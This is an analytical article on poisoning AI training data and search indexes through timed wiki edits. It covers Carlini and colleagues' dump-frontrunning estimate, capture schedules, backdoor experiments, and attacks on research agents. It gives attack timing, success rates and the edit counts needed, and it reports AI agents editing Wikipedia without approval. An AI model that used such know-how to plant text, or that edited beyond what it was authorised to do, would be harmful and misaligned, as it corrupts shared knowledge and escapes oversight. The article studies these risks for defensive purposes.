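They do consider Common Crawl open to attack, but through expired domains, where timing hardly matters because the buyer can wait for the next crawl. An attacker can't wait like that on a wiki that other people patrol, so an unpredictable crawl is harder to exploit there. If a wiki publishes no dumps, such a crawl may still be the main way its text reaches a training set.

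Search engines also set their own schedules for visiting pages. They generally return more often to pages that change a lot or attract many readers, and they don't announce individual visits. A website's operator can see past visits in the server logs and may find a pattern. Ordinary Wikipedia editors can't see its logs, so they would have to infer a visit afterward from changes in the search results.

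Companies that want fresher text than a monthly dump can use Wikimedia Enterprise, the Wikimedia Foundation's commercial service. According to the Foundation, the Snapshot service supplies regularly updated bulk files of articles as readers see them, and the On-demand service returns single articles on request. Enterprise also offers a real-time feed of changes.

These services differ in who sets the capture time. Snapshots are scheduled, so their timing could in principle be predictable, as it was for the old dumps, although Carlini and colleagues didn't measure it. With On-demand, the capture happens when the customer's software requests the article. A customer on the real-time feed receives a damaging edit and its repair soon after each is made, so their copy stays wrong for about as long as the live article does, provided their software replaces the old text each time. If they copy the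 feed's latest state into a search index only once a week, what enters the index depends on the time of that weekly copy, which outsiders are unlikely to know.

Customers may find it easier to check what they have received, whichever service they use. Each article in Wikimedia Enterprise's older bulk files came with details of its revision and the date of its last change. If a bad sentence turns up later, a developer can check the page history to see whether the copy came from a damaged revision.

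An outsider usually can't predict when someone's question will trigger a live fetch. Attackers can trigger one by asking the question themselves, but then the wrong answer normally goes only to them. An agent that reads the same article every morning is more predictable, but only to people who know its settings.

An attacker may not need to predict when an article on a subject in the news will be copied. If people ask about the subject so often that a chatbot fetches the article once a minute on average, planted text that lasts five minutes will get into about five answers, whenever the attacker adds it.

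## The race between revert and copy

Carlini and colleagues estimated that 6.5% of well-timed bad edits to English Wikipedia would end up in a dump. They calculated this by combining their revert times with their predictions of when the dump would capture each page.

The figure was calculated from public records, and nobody has carried out such an attack to show that it works. Carlini and colleagues made no edits to Wikipedia and only downloaded files from official sources, because they thought a live test would harm its volunteer editors. They described the weakness to researchers at Wikimedia, who acknowledged it before the paper came out.

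Their introduction describes attacks that "guarantee" malicious text will appear in datasets, but they estimate that about fourteen in fifteen edits timed this way would miss the dump.

### Too late or too early

A bad edit misses the dump if it is made after the export program has copied the page, or if somebody reverts it before the program gets there. Making the edit earlier reduces the first risk but increases the second.

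Carlini and colleagues time each edit by adding the same shift, a, to the page's predicted capture time. If a is minus 30 minutes, every edit goes in half an hour before the predicted capture. The shift also corrects for a tendency to predict captures too early or too late.

They don't know when the program really copied each page, only the earliest and latest times at which it could have done so. They therefore score each edit pessimistically at both ends. It counts as in time only if it comes no later than the earliest possible capture, and it then has to stay live until the latest possible one. In symbols,

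A(a) = (1/N) × Σ (1 − pᵢ) × bᵢ

N is the number of pages, and Σ sums over all of them. For page i, pᵢ is the probability that somebody reverts the edit before the latest possible capture, and bᵢ is 1 if the edit is in time and 0 otherwise. Both pᵢ and bᵢ depend on a. A(a) is the average chance of success over all pages, and the published estimate is the highest A(a) among the shifts tried.

This example uses three invented pages, Harbour, Museum and Windmill. An outsider predicts that the program will copy all three at noon. The page histories later show that it copied Harbour between 11:55 and 12:00 and Museum between 11:30 and 12:30. People rarely edit Windmill, so its history shows only that the program copied it sometime in the 24 hours up to noon. The chances below use the English Wikipedia survival curve, in which 50% of bad edits are still live after five minutes, 35% after half an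 hour, 32% after an hour and 10% after a day.

| Time of all three edits | Harbour | Museum | Windmill | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12:00 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 11:55 | 50% | 0 | 0 | 17% |
| 11:30 | 35% | 32% | 0 | 22% |
| 12:00 the day before | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |

If the edits are made at 11:30, the Harbour edit has to last 30 minutes and the Museum edit an hour. Windmill scores zero because the program might have copied it before 11:30. The average is 22%, and no other time does better, so that would be the estimate for this tiny wiki, with a shift of minus 30 minutes.

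Windmill's zero may be much too low. If the program really copied it at noon, an edit at 11:30 had a 35% chance of still being there. This is why Carlini and colleagues call their result a lower bound. Using one shift for every page also lowers the score. Choosing the best time for each page separately would give 50%, 32% and 10%, or 31% on average, but nobody could choose those times in advance because the gaps become visible only after the dump.

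### Why the estimate is so far below 32%

Before doing the full calculation, Carlini and colleagues give a rougher argument that the attack should succeed often, because an attacker could time an edit to within about an hour of the page's capture on average, and about 32% of reverts take longer than an hour. This argument overlooks that an edit within an hour of the capture may come after it, and would then miss the snapshot however slowly editors work.

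Suppose every edit that came in time then had to last an hour. About 32% would survive, so an overall figure of 6.5% would mean that only one page in five counted as in time. The real waits surely vary more than this, but the pessimistic scoring must score many pages as zero.

Even this account is hard to reconcile with the published averages. The one-hour figure is the average distance between the prediction and the far edge of the gap. If it is right, at most about one page in 23 can be off by more than 23 hours, because otherwise the average would exceed an hour. Moving every edit 23 hours earlier would therefore put at least 95% of them in time. Nearly all of those would have to last about a day. Since 10% of bad edits last that long, the score would be a little over 9%. The best shift must score at least that much, but the published maximum is 6.5%.

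The 6.5% estimate seems low for the data behind it, most likely because Carlini and colleagues tried only shorter shifts. That would be reasonable, because outsiders learned a run's exact start time once it had begun. The averages could also be less precise than they look. A low figure fits the researchers' description of the estimate as conservative, but it also suggests that the estimate isn't accurate to a tenth of a percentage point.

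### A success rate for each edit

Carlini and colleagues also write that they could "poison 6.5% of Wikipedia documents". That figure is an average over every page, calculated as though the attacker had edited each page once. Somebody who edited 1,000 pages should expect about 65 of the edits to reach the dump, a minute share of Wikipedia.

An attacker would have to edit every article to alter 6.5% of the whole. *VEWS* (Kumar, Spezzano and Subrahmanian, 2015), a study of how to spot vandals early, put English Wikipedia at more than 4.6 million articles. Editing them all during a dump that took about a day would require about 53 edits a second. The 17,027 blocked vandals in the same study made 160,651 edits in total, so the attack would need nearly 29 times as many.

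The successes probably wouldn't be spread evenly between dumps either, so an average of 6.5% could mean almost none in one dump and many in the next. If a run went faster than expected, many edits would all be too late, and if the main anti-vandalism bot were down, many more than usual would survive.

People tend to drop the caveats when they repeat the number. In slides for a talk, Carlini and colleagues shortened it to "We can poison >5% of English Wikipedia". In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) went further and interpreted it as at least 6.5% of Wikipedia's tokens, the word fragments that language models process. Wikipedia made up 4.3% of the training data for OLMo, an open language model, so they calculated that an attacker could poison up to 0.27% of that data through Wikipedia alone. Nicholas Carlini and Florian Tramèr worked on both the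 original estimate and the 2024 paper.

The 0.27% figure would be right only if the attacker edited every article and replaced its entire text each time. A planted sentence changes only a few of an article's tokens, and replacing a whole article is the kind of damage editors notice fastest.

The mistake doesn't affect Zhang and colleagues' experiments, in which they trained models on deliberately poisoned text. When they poisoned 0.1% of the data, three of their four attacks still had a measurable effect after later training. One attack, which made a model produce gibberish in response to a trigger phrase, needed only 0.001%. Cutting 0.27% by a factor of a hundred would leave 0.0027%, which is still enough for the gibberish attack but far below the 0.1% used in the other experiments.

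A success rate is more useful for estimating how many attempts an attacker would need. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) divides the number of poisoned documents wanted by the chance that each attempt succeeds. It cites earlier work in which 250 documents were enough to plant a hidden trigger in a model. If each edit has a 6.5% chance of success, planting that many would take about 3,800 Wikipedia edits. An attacker targeting a search index built from a dump may want to falsify only one article, in which case the relevant figure is the chance that a single edit succeeds.

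### Other languages

Carlini and colleagues repeated the calculation for the languages in Wiki-40B, a collection of Wikipedia text in 40 languages that developers often use to train multilingual models. They covered 35 of the 39 languages other than English. They left out German, Chinese and Czech because they couldn't get the dumps for the dates they studied, and Tagalog because it had too little data.

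| Result | Estimated success per edit |
|---|---|
| Lowest of the 35 | 0.95% |
| English, for comparison | 6.5% |
| Median of the 35 | 8.2% |
| Highest of the 35 | 25.3% |

Twenty-two of the 35 wikis were easier to poison than English Wikipedia. Carlini and colleagues attribute this mainly to more predictable captures on smaller wikis. Spanish, Danish and Italian, which they count among the larger wikis, were about as easy to poison as English.

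A wiki with a low score isn't necessarily safe. Slovak and Slovenian Wikipedia, where edits are rare, resemble Windmill in the invented example because the formula doesn't count an edit that falls inside the wide gap around a capture. A patroller on a small wiki could easily be slower than one on English Wikipedia.

The high scores are easier to interpret because the scoring is pessimistic about timing. They still depend on revert times identified from incomplete lists of words in edit comments, and Carlini and colleagues say that blocks and limits on editing make such rates unlikely in practice. The median is only about a quarter higher than the English figure, so it is fair to say that smaller wikis are more exposed as a group, but this is a poor guide to how exposed any one of them is.

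### Do ordinary reverts predict what would happen to planted text?

No research preprint from 2024 to 2026 appears to have repeated the calculation, although a replication could have appeared elsewhere. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025), a survey of the field, repeats the Wikipedia finding as evidence that brief edits can poison training data. Graf and colleagues come closest to a critique, but their objection concerns what happens to text after capture, and the assumptions about editing have had less attention.

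One assumption is that planted text lasts as long as the edits people ordinarily revert. Many of those edits aren't malicious. *Computational Sociology of Humans and Machines; Conflict and Collaboration* (2024) points out that editors often use reverts in disputes, even when all of them are experienced. Two people arguing over a paragraph may undo each other's work within minutes because both are watching the page. Their reverts make the survival curve fall faster, but they don't show how soon anyone would notice a false date on an undisputed page.

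The calculation probably also makes planted text look shorter-lived because of how it combines pages. The survival curve counts every revert once, so pages with many reverts dominate it, but the success rate counts every page once. Suppose one celebrity's article on a wiki gets 1,000 reverts, all within two minutes, and 100 village articles get one revert each, after ten hours. The curve would show 91% of bad edits reverted within two minutes, but if an attacker edited each of the 101 pages once, 100 of those edits would last for hours.

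Both points suggest that 6.5% is too low for a careful falsehood on a quiet page, though it could easily be too high for crude or repetitive text.

### A time shift chosen with hindsight

Carlini and colleagues admit that they "cheat" by trying many shifts on an existing dump and keeping the one that scored best on it. A real attacker has to choose a shift before the program reaches the page.

This would matter a great deal in the three-page example, where choosing 11:31 instead of 11:30 turns Museum's 32% into zero and cuts the average from 22% to about 12%. With millions of pages, a minute's difference moves only a few of them across the line, and a single adjustable number can't be fitted very closely to chance details.

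A change in the speed of the whole run is a greater danger for the attacker. If the next dump ran 40 minutes faster than the last, a shift that had been ideal would be too small for many pages. Carlini and colleagues reply that an attacker could improve both the predictions and the shift by using more past dumps than they did. That is plausible for a process as regular as the one they observed in 2022. Choosing the shift on one run and scoring it on the next would be a fairer test and would show how much of the 6.5% depends on hindsight.

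### Trying again after a revert

The calculation assumes the attacker makes only one edit per page. Carlini and colleagues regard this as pessimistic, because an attacker interested in a particular article could put the text back after each revert.

Kumar and colleagues compared 17,027 registered users whom administrators had blocked for vandalism with 16,549 users who weren't on the blocked list. All had registered between January 2013 and July 2014. When a vandal edited a page again after having earlier work there reverted, the new edit survived in 32.2% of cases, compared with 89.87% for the other users.

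So persistence sometimes works, even for people whom administrators end up blocking. The study counted an edit as surviving if nobody undid it within the next 15 edits to the page, which might take an afternoon on a busy article or a year on a quiet one. An edit that somebody removed after three days can count as reverted, even though a dump could have copied it in the meantime. The share of repeat edits still live after an hour was therefore probably higher than 32.2%.

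The data is a loose guide to poisoning for other reasons too. A vandal's second edit may differ from the first, and might even be harmless. The sample leaves out unregistered users and anyone whose vandalism nobody caught. The comparison is also between two kinds of user, so it doesn't show whether a vandal's second attempt does better or worse than the first.

If repeated attempts were independent and each had a 6.5% chance, at least one of two would succeed 12.6% of the time, and at least one of three 18.3%. These figures are only a rough illustration, because a retry fails if the program has already copied the page, and each revert draws another editor's attention to the article.

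Repeated edits are also conspicuous. When vandals in the study returned to a page they had edited before, their previous edit there had been reverted in 34.36% of cases, compared with 4.8% for other users. Patrollers can easily look for this pattern, so somebody who keeps restoring a sentence may keep it on the page for a few more minutes but lose the account.

### Rate limits, blocks and protected pages

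The formula assumes that the attacker can save every edit. Carlini and colleagues don't believe this would hold for a large attack. They expect limits on editing speed and bans on IP addresses to prevent anyone from reaching 6.5% of the encyclopedia.

The blocked vandals in the 2015 study made about nine edits each. At that rate, the 3,800 edits needed for 250 poisoned pages would take roughly 400 accounts. Automatic systems can detect vandals sooner. Kumar and colleagues found that ClueBot NG identified 12,576 of the vandals after an average of 3.78 edits, while their own system identified 15,203 after an average of 2.13. These figures are old, and identifying a vandal isn't the same as blocking one, but they suggest that a single account would be stopped well before it made thousands of obvious edits.

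Rate limits and blocks do little to stop an attacker who wants to change one article. A single edit doesn't exceed a rate limit, and a block imposed after the snapshot is taken doesn't remove the edit from the dump. These measures reduce the number of attempts far more than they reduce the chance that any one attempt succeeds.

Page protection can stop even a single edit. *Wikipedia in Wartime* (2024) describes how vandals changed the title in the summary box of the article on Russia's invasion of Ukraine from "Invasion" to "Liberation". Within 12 hours, only people with more than 500 edits and more than 30 days on Wikipedia could edit the article, which blocked newly created accounts completely. But frontrunning takes only minutes, so protection works best on articles that already have it when the attacker arrives.

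English Wikipedia also has a milder form of protection called Pending Changes, which hides edits by new and unregistered users by default. According to *Challenges in Restructuring Community-based Moderation* (2024), the community agreed to use it for articles that people seldom edit but often vandalise. This includes some of the quiet pages where bad edits might otherwise last longest. A hidden edit may still end up in a dump, though, because it creates a revision. If the export program takes the newest revision, approved or not, the file could contain text that ordinary readers never saw.

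### From the dump to the training set

An edit that reaches the dump still has to get through any cleaning the developer does before training. Graf and colleagues criticise earlier work, including the Wikipedia estimate, for ignoring this step. They calculate the chance that planted text ends up in a training set by multiplying three probabilities: that the attacker can place the text on a page, that the copy contains it, and that the filters keep it. The Wikipedia estimate covers only the second, which amounts to treating the other two as certain.

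Graf and colleagues simulated planting text in the comment sections of web pages, without posting anything on live sites, to see how much the filters matter. They found comments on 3.4% of the pages they sampled. When they replaced real comments with planted ones, 71.9% survived the conversion from web page to plain text, and 5.5% of those then passed the filters. Multiplying these three rates gives an overall chance of 0.13%.

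Filters seem unlikely to treat Wikipedia the same way. If they did, 6.5% would shrink to less than 0.4%. Pages with their natural comments passed the filters only 7.2% of the time, so the filters rejected most of these pages whether or not they contained poison. An encyclopedia article with one false sentence is still fluent, well-organised English, which these filters tend to keep. Zhang and colleagues also note that the developers of OLMo didn't apply their toxicity filter to Wikipedia articles at all.

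*Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) tested whether common filters can tell poisoned text from clean text. For three published sets of poisoned data, the share that survived filtering was always within 6.4 percentage points of the share for the matching clean data. One widely used quality classifier passed 42.6% of the text from Poison Fountain, a source of deliberately poisoned material, but only 11.2% of ordinary English pages from a raw web crawl, evidently because the poisoned text looked better written than most of the web.

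Some developers also have a language model rewrite their training text. In tests by Graf and colleagues, rewriting removed the gibberish and repeated instructions used in some attacks, but about two-thirds of the planted claims meant to change a model's beliefs kept their meaning.

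## How briefly text must survive

Planted text has no minimum survival time because it only has to be live at the instant a system copies the page. Few people know when that will be, so in practice the text has to last through the range of times when the copy might happen.

Someone who can predict a capture to within an hour may need the text to survive for most of that hour. An ordinary vandal doesn't time edits to captures, so whether the damage is still there at the next one is a matter of luck.

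The results below are estimates of how much an untimed edit depends on luck and how much timing improves its odds. They are calculated from published revert times and simplified copying schedules, and none were measured on a real index.

### Vandalism at a random moment

Suppose a system copies a page every T hours, and somebody damages the page at a moment that has nothing to do with the schedule. The wait until the next capture, C, is then equally likely to be anything from zero to T. An edit that lasts R hours gets into the copy if C is shorter than R, which happens in R out of every T cases. An edit that outlasts the whole interval is certain to get in. Over many edits, this gives

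chance of capture = mean of min(R, T) ÷ T

where min(R, T) is the smaller of the edit's lifetime and the capture interval.

Carlini and colleagues give an average lifetime of 2.5 hours for bad edits on English Wikipedia. If every bad edit lasted exactly that long, a monthly dump would capture about 0.3% of them (2.5 ÷ 730), since an average month has about 730 hours. A search index that copied the page every day would capture about 10% (2.5 ÷ 24).

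Both figures are probably too low because real lifetimes vary so much. On a smooth version of the English survival curve, bad edits last about four hours on average, even counting only the first day. That raises the daily index's share to about 17%.

The share of bad edits that a monthly dump captures depends almost entirely on when editors remove the 10% that are still live after a day. If editors removed all of these as soon as the day ended, the dump would capture about 0.5% of bad edits. If all of them lasted the month, it would capture about 10%. The true figure must be between the two, and revert times for the first day can't narrow the range.

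Bad edits that are never found raise the chance again. If one bad edit in ten is never found, a monthly dump captures at least 10% of them, however quickly editors remove the rest. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov, 2026) describes an editor on Chinese Wikipedia who wrote hundreds of fake articles about Russian history, which went undiscovered for over a decade. A fake article that stands for ten years appears in 120 monthly dumps, so its author doesn't need to time the edit.

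The formula also assumes that vandalism is spread evenly around the clock. If most of it came during the American school day, a daily capture in the middle of the American night would include less of it than the formula predicts.

### Why copying less often doesn't help

A monthly copy is no safer than a daily one. It captures far fewer bad edits, but those edits stay in it for a month instead of a day, and the two effects cancel out exactly.

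Imagine 292 pranks on 292 different pages, each live for 2.5 hours. Together they make 730 hours of damage on the live wiki.

| How often the copy is refreshed | Pranks captured | Time each one stays in the copy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every hour | all 292 | 2.5 hours on average | 730 hours |
| Every day | about 30 | 24 hours | about 730 hours |
| Every month | about 1 | 730 hours | about 730 hours |

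An average prank therefore contaminates the copy for 2.5 hours, exactly as long as it contaminates the live page. The same holds when lifetimes vary. If captures are T hours apart, an edit that lasts R hours is captured R ÷ T times on average, and each capture makes the copy wrong for T hours, so the expected contamination lasts R hours. Averaged over all edits, this equals their mean lifetime, whatever the interval between captures.

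How often pages are copied changes how the wrong answers are spread across them, but not the expected number of wrong answers, provided people ask about all the pages equally often and at a steady rate. With hourly copying, all 292 pages are wrong for a short time, whereas with monthly copying, probably only one page is wrong, but it stays wrong for a month. Users might well prefer hourly copying, since a question repeated later in the day would get the right answer.

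The result holds only if each refresh replaces the old text, which doesn't happen with a dataset published as a fixed file. Suppose a developer takes one monthly dump and uses it for five years. A 2.5-hour prank from the month before the dump still has only a 0.3% chance of getting in, but if it does, it stays for 60 months instead of one. Its expected stay is therefore 60 times as long, or 150 hours. Pranks made after the dump can't get in.

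A later capture also won't correct the copy if the index adds new passages without deleting the old ones, or if nobody finds the error in the wiki.

### What timing changes

The calculation above assumes that the damage occurs at a random moment. Someone who chooses the moment can have a much better chance of capture than R ÷ T, and captured text stays in the copy just as long. If p is the chance that the text is live at the capture, its expected stay in the copy is p × T, ignoring the few edits that are still live at the next capture.

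About 32% of bad edits on English Wikipedia last at least an hour. If somebody made an edit exactly an hour before a monthly capture, p would be 32%, and the expected stay would be

0.32 × 730 ≈ 234 hours

which is nearly ten days, compared with 2.5 hours for an edit at a random time. The live page is damaged for no longer than before. Timing makes the stay in the copy about 94 times as long.

Few attackers could manage exactly an hour, and some of their edits would come too late. With the 6.5% success rate that Carlini and colleagues calculated, the expected stay in a monthly copy is about 47 hours, still 19 times as long as for a random edit. Text added a few seconds before the capture will almost certainly be included, so text that is live for only seconds could stay in the copy for a month.

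The gain from timing an edit depends heavily on how often the system copies the page. With a daily capture and the same 32%, the expected stay is 7.7 hours, only about three times the figure for a random edit. Frequent copying doesn't reduce the total damage from ordinary vandalism, but it limits how much a single well-timed edit can achieve, because the next capture replaces the text within a day. It also gives an attacker more captures to target, so it doesn't limit a campaign of repeated edits in the same way.

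### When the page is read live

A tool that fetches pages live doesn't depend on a capture schedule. Planted text affects its answer only if the text is on the page when the tool reads it, and the next answer after the revert is correct again.

A short-lived falsehood may reach nobody. If tools fetch an article 100 times a day and the falsehood stands for five minutes, the expected number of wrong answers is about 0.35, so there is roughly a 70% chance that nobody gets one.

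But if the tool caches each fetched page for an hour, text that was live for one second can appear in answers for up to an hour. An agent with long-term memory could keep the text much longer. Xu and colleagues describe several attacks that plant records in an agent's memory, where they can affect its later planning and actions. The wiki page may have been corrected months before the false text affects what the agent does.

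Many tools that appear to read the web live also depend on an older copy. The research agents that Zhang and colleagues tested query a search engine, which returns a list of pages with a snippet of about 25 words from each. For Reddit pages, the agents saw only the snippet by default, because Reddit blocks simple automated requests. The snippets come from the search engine's own index, which lags behind the live page. An agent can therefore repeat text deleted yesterday or miss text added ten minutes ago.

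### From the index to the answer

Planted text in a search index changes an answer only if the search finds the page and the model then uses the planted part.

Zhang and colleagues measured these steps for three open-source "deep-research" agents, which break a question into many searches and write a report with citations. They used 176 questions on 11 topics, such as cancelling a subscription or finding a restaurant in Austin. For each topic and agent, they picked the user-written page that the agent's searches returned most often. They then used a program to intercept the search results and add about 13 words recommending an invented product or business before the results reached the agent, so they didn't have to post anything on the live web.

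| Agent | Search returned the altered page | Report cited the page | Report mentioned the invented name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 60.6% | 60.6% | 30.7% |
| STORM | 76.2% | 55.2% | 37.1% |
| OmniThink | 57.4% | 34.4% | 21.7% |

Co-STORM cited the altered page every time a search returned it, mostly because it adds every snippet it retrieves to its store of evidence. The page also had genuine content worth citing. A better measure of harm is whether the report named the invented business, and Co-STORM's reports named it in about half of the cases in which the agent had seen the text.

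The topic made a large difference. Once the text reached the agents, an invented roadside assistance company appeared in 45% to 100% of their reports, but an invented cryptocurrency appeared in at most 30%, and in none of STORM's. Zhang and colleagues guess that models are more likely to discount an unknown cryptocurrency than an unknown towing service.

Thirteen words make up about half of a 25-word snippet, so the researchers also appended a passage of about 130 words to complete Reddit threads. The planted text was then less than 4% of everything the agents retrieved. Co-STORM still mentioned the invented name in 52.5% of the reports for which it had retrieved the text, and OmniThink in 29.7%. Surrounding the text with much more genuine material evidently gave little protection.

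These results are only a loose guide to wikis. Most of the user-written pages the agents found were on Reddit. Wikipedia was one of five smaller sites that together supplied less than 9% of them, partly because the questions asked for advice and recommendations, which an encyclopedia doesn't give. A false date in an encyclopedia article might mislead agents more often than an advertisement does, since it replaces the correct date and nothing else on the page contradicts it. But an agent that checks several sources would find the correct date elsewhere, so the false date might also mislead them less often.

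Commercial agents may differ too. Zhang and colleagues couldn't intercept the agents' searches, so they counted citations. User-written pages made up 12.1% of the sources that Google's Gemini Deep Research cited for the same questions, and 0.4% of those that OpenAI's Deep Research cited.

The experiment also assumed that the planted text was always there when the search returned the page, as though no moderator ever removed it and the search index was always up to date. Zhang and colleagues say they did not measure how long such text would survive or how long it would take to reach an index, the two things that matter most for timing.

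Multiplying the chance of capture by Co-STORM's 30.7% gives a rough estimate of the chance that a report written soon after the next capture would repeat the planted text. The result is about one in 1,000 for an edit made at a random time with a monthly index, and about one in ten for an edit with a 32% chance of capture. The 30.7% rate comes from Reddit snippets, so the hundredfold difference between the two estimates is more reliable than either estimate.

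### From the dump to the model

Whether planted text was live for a second or a year makes no difference once a snapshot has captured it. Its effect on a model trained later depends on how many captured pages contain planted text and what the model learns from them.

The figure of 250 documents used earlier is the main result of *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), by Souly, Rando and colleagues. They trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Each training set contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, scattered at random. Each poisoned document started with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random word fragments. The aim was to create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only after the trigger. In this case, the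 model should write normally until the phrase appears and then produce gibberish.

The attack worked on models of every size with 250 poisoned documents, but not with 100. The largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the poison made up only 0.00016% of their training data, but they were about as easy to poison. Researchers had usually assumed that an attacker needs to poison a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make large models much harder to attack.

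For a wiki, this means an attacker doesn't need to plant more documents as training sets grow. It also makes timing more valuable. A prank made at a random time and left up for 2.5 hours has a 0.3% chance of entering a monthly dump. At that rate, getting 250 documents into one dump would take about 73,000 edits, compared with 3,800 at a success rate of 6.5%. Both edit counts are too low for this particular attack, because anti-vandalism bots are fastest at removing edits that turn an article into several hundred random word fragments.

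Souly and colleagues controlled whole documents and taught models to react to a rare phrase that ordinary text never uses in that way. A false sentence in one wiki article, by contrast, competes with every other document that gives the correct fact. It would probably have little effect on what a model learns about a president's birth date, and more on what it learns about a village bandstand that no other page mentions. The experiments didn't test this, so their figure of 250 documents is not an estimate of how many edits it would take to teach a model a false claim.

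Later training can also weaken what a model has learned. In a separate experiment on an existing model with 6.9 billion parameters, Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor that switched the model's output from English to German. The backdoor worked almost every time at first, but its success rate slowly fell as they continued training on clean text for at least 1,700 more steps. The size of the drop depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned text. Since they tried only three mixtures, they draw no conclusion about which kind makes a backdoor last longest.

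### Damage that reached other products

The clearest documented case of vandalism persisting elsewhere after it was reverted comes from OpenStreetMap, a world map that volunteers edit much as they edit Wikipedia. On 10 August 2018, a user renamed New York and several of its landmarks after far-right memes, including an antisemitic name for the city. According to The Map Room's *Anti-Semitic Map Vandalism Strikes Mapbox* (2018), volunteers quickly reverted the changes and blocked the user. By then the changes had entered the review process at Mapbox, a company that supplies maps to other firms' apps. Mapbox's system flagged them on 16 August, but a human reviewer approved the new name for New York by mistake.

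The slur appeared on Mapbox's public map on 30 August, twenty days after the original edit. Mapbox (2018) reported that its customers were exposed to it for four hours, and that it might last longer on devices that had saved the map during that time. A member of OpenStreetMap's data working group, quoted by TechSpot (2018) that day, said the vandalism had been "promptly reverted and fixed" but could still appear wherever somebody was using an old copy. Mapbox had nearly three weeks to notice the revert, but apparently nobody compared the waiting edit with the current map.

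Wikipedia's best-known case is harder to interpret. On 31 May 2018, a box in Google's search results listed "Nazism" among the ideologies of the California Republican Party. Poynter (2018), a journalism institute, reported that somebody had added the word to Wikipedia that day, that it was removed within a minute, and that Google seemed to have copied the page before the removal. If so, a minute or less was long enough for the text to reach Google's search results.

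The page history points to an earlier edit as the more likely source. *Wikipedia Blamed For Google Linking California GOP To Nazism* (Associated Press, 2018) reports that an anonymous user had already added the word on 24 May, and that it stayed for a week before another editor removed it. The edit that lasted a minute was a second attempt. If Google copied the page once a day at an arbitrary time, it would certainly have caught the first edit but would have had only one chance in 1,440 of catching the second. A minute would still be enough if Google's systems responded to each edit as it happened.

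The first edit probably lasted so long because hardly anyone could see it. In a statement in Engadget's *Google search showed ‘Nazism’ as a California Republican Party ideology* (2018), Wikimedia said the vandalism wasn't visible to readers in the article's text. Google said the error would have gone away by itself "once we processed the removal from Wikipedia". So the box outlived the revert, but probably only by hours, because Google took the section down the same day.

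Google also told Poynter that less than 0.1% of the Wikipedia edits that show up in these boxes are vandalism. Wikimedia estimated at the time that vandalism made up about 2.5% of all daily edits. If the two figures are comparable, quick reverts and Google's filters together kept out at least 96% of bad edits. But nobody outside Google could check its figure, and the edits that feed these boxes may differ from the rest.

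In November 2018, Apple's voice assistant, Siri, showed a picture of a penis when people asked who Donald Trump was, because vandals had put the image in his Wikipedia article. USA Today reproduced the error on an iPhone on a Thursday evening that month, while Google's assistant showed the correct pictures (*Don't ask Siri about Donald Trump today*, 2018).

Reports at the time offered two explanations for the image in Siri's answer. Mayo, in 9to5Mac's *Siri is currently showing a very NSFW image*, thought that Siri had probably copied the page while the image was up and not yet refreshed it. In iMore's *Apple swaps Siri to web results when Trump prank whacks Wikipedia*, a Wikipedia administrator concluded that Siri was reading Wikipedia more or less in real time. Three accounts had kept restoring the image for about two hours and five minutes while other editors removed it, and Siri's answer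 had switched back and forth with the edits.

If the administrator was right, Siri was fetching the page live and stopped showing the image once it was reverted. Each time vandals restored the image, Siri could pick it up for another few minutes. But Mayo also noticed that the error appeared in some regions and not in others, which would be easier to explain if Apple kept separate copies that refreshed at different times. Both accounts may be partly true, since a copy that lasts only a few minutes would look almost live to someone watching the page history.

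In December 2019, Amazon's assistant, Alexa, read out a passage urging self-harm to a British woman who had asked about the heart. The Washington Times (2019) traced the wording to Wikipedia's article on the cardiac cycle, which had "once briefly contained" it. Here too, it is unclear whether Alexa read the article while the passage was live or used an older copy. Settling that would require knowing when the passage was added, when it was removed and when Alexa read it out.

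None of these cases is evidence of frontrunning. The people who made the edits seem to have wanted to shock readers, and other companies' systems then spread the edits. In 2018 Wikimedia told Poynter that it had no data on vandalism meant to manipulate other platforms, so deliberate attempts could have gone unrecognised.

People now plant text for AI systems to find, at least on Reddit. After an early draft of the study by Zhang and colleagues became public, moderators of Reddit forums about medical supplements said this was already happening in their forums, and one forum changed its moderation rules. Zhang and colleagues then ran 460 questions about supplements through Co-STORM, again without posting anything. About 10% of the reports mentioned a compound that doesn't exist. The moderators' accounts are evidence of attempts, but they don't show how often the planted text reached an answer,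 or whether any of it still did after it was removed.

Automated programs have also started editing wikis without permission. In October 2026, the Wikimedia Foundation announced that it had found edits it believed came from AI agents run by OpenAI. Almost all were test edits in sandboxes, which are practice pages, and none were on pages that general readers would see. A few changed the settings of a citation tool, probably to make it fetch data from other websites. Wikipedia allows bots if their operators disclose them and the community approves, but nobody had asked for approval.

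This is evidence that agents can and do edit wikis on their own, but not that planted text reached a dataset or an index. Sandbox text could still end up in some copies, because Wikimedia's new export includes every kind of page. The Foundation found no sign that the agents had used its systems to coordinate with one another or had compromised any data.

The agents read far more than they wrote. The Foundation says they crawled millions of pages, mainly on Wikidata and Wikimedia Commons, and sent so many queries that they may have contributed to a partial outage of Wikidata's query service in May.

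## What fixing a dataset to named revisions does and does not prevent

Revision pinning means recording exactly which revision of each page a dataset contains, so that everyone who builds or checks the dataset uses the same text. The record can be a revision number, a hash of the text, or both. For each page i, a fully pinned dataset lists

(pageᵢ, rᵢ, hᵢ)

where rᵢ is the number of the chosen revision and hᵢ is the hash of its text. A user fetches revision rᵢ, hashes the text that arrives, and keeps it only if the result equals hᵢ.

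This fixes the text once somebody has chosen it. Whether the text was worth fixing depends on how they chose.

### Three ways to choose a revision

The table gives the history of an invented article about a lighthouse that opened in 1871. The revision numbers are shorter than real ones.

| Revision | Saved | What happened | Opening year in the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 501 | 3 March | An editor tidied the article and a reviewer approved it | 1871 |
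| 502 | 9 June, 10:00 | A newcomer changed the year | 1817 |
| 503 | 9 June, 10:20 | Another editor added a sentence about the keeper's cottage | 1817 |
| 504 | 10 June, 09:00 | A patroller restored the text of revision 501 | 1871 |

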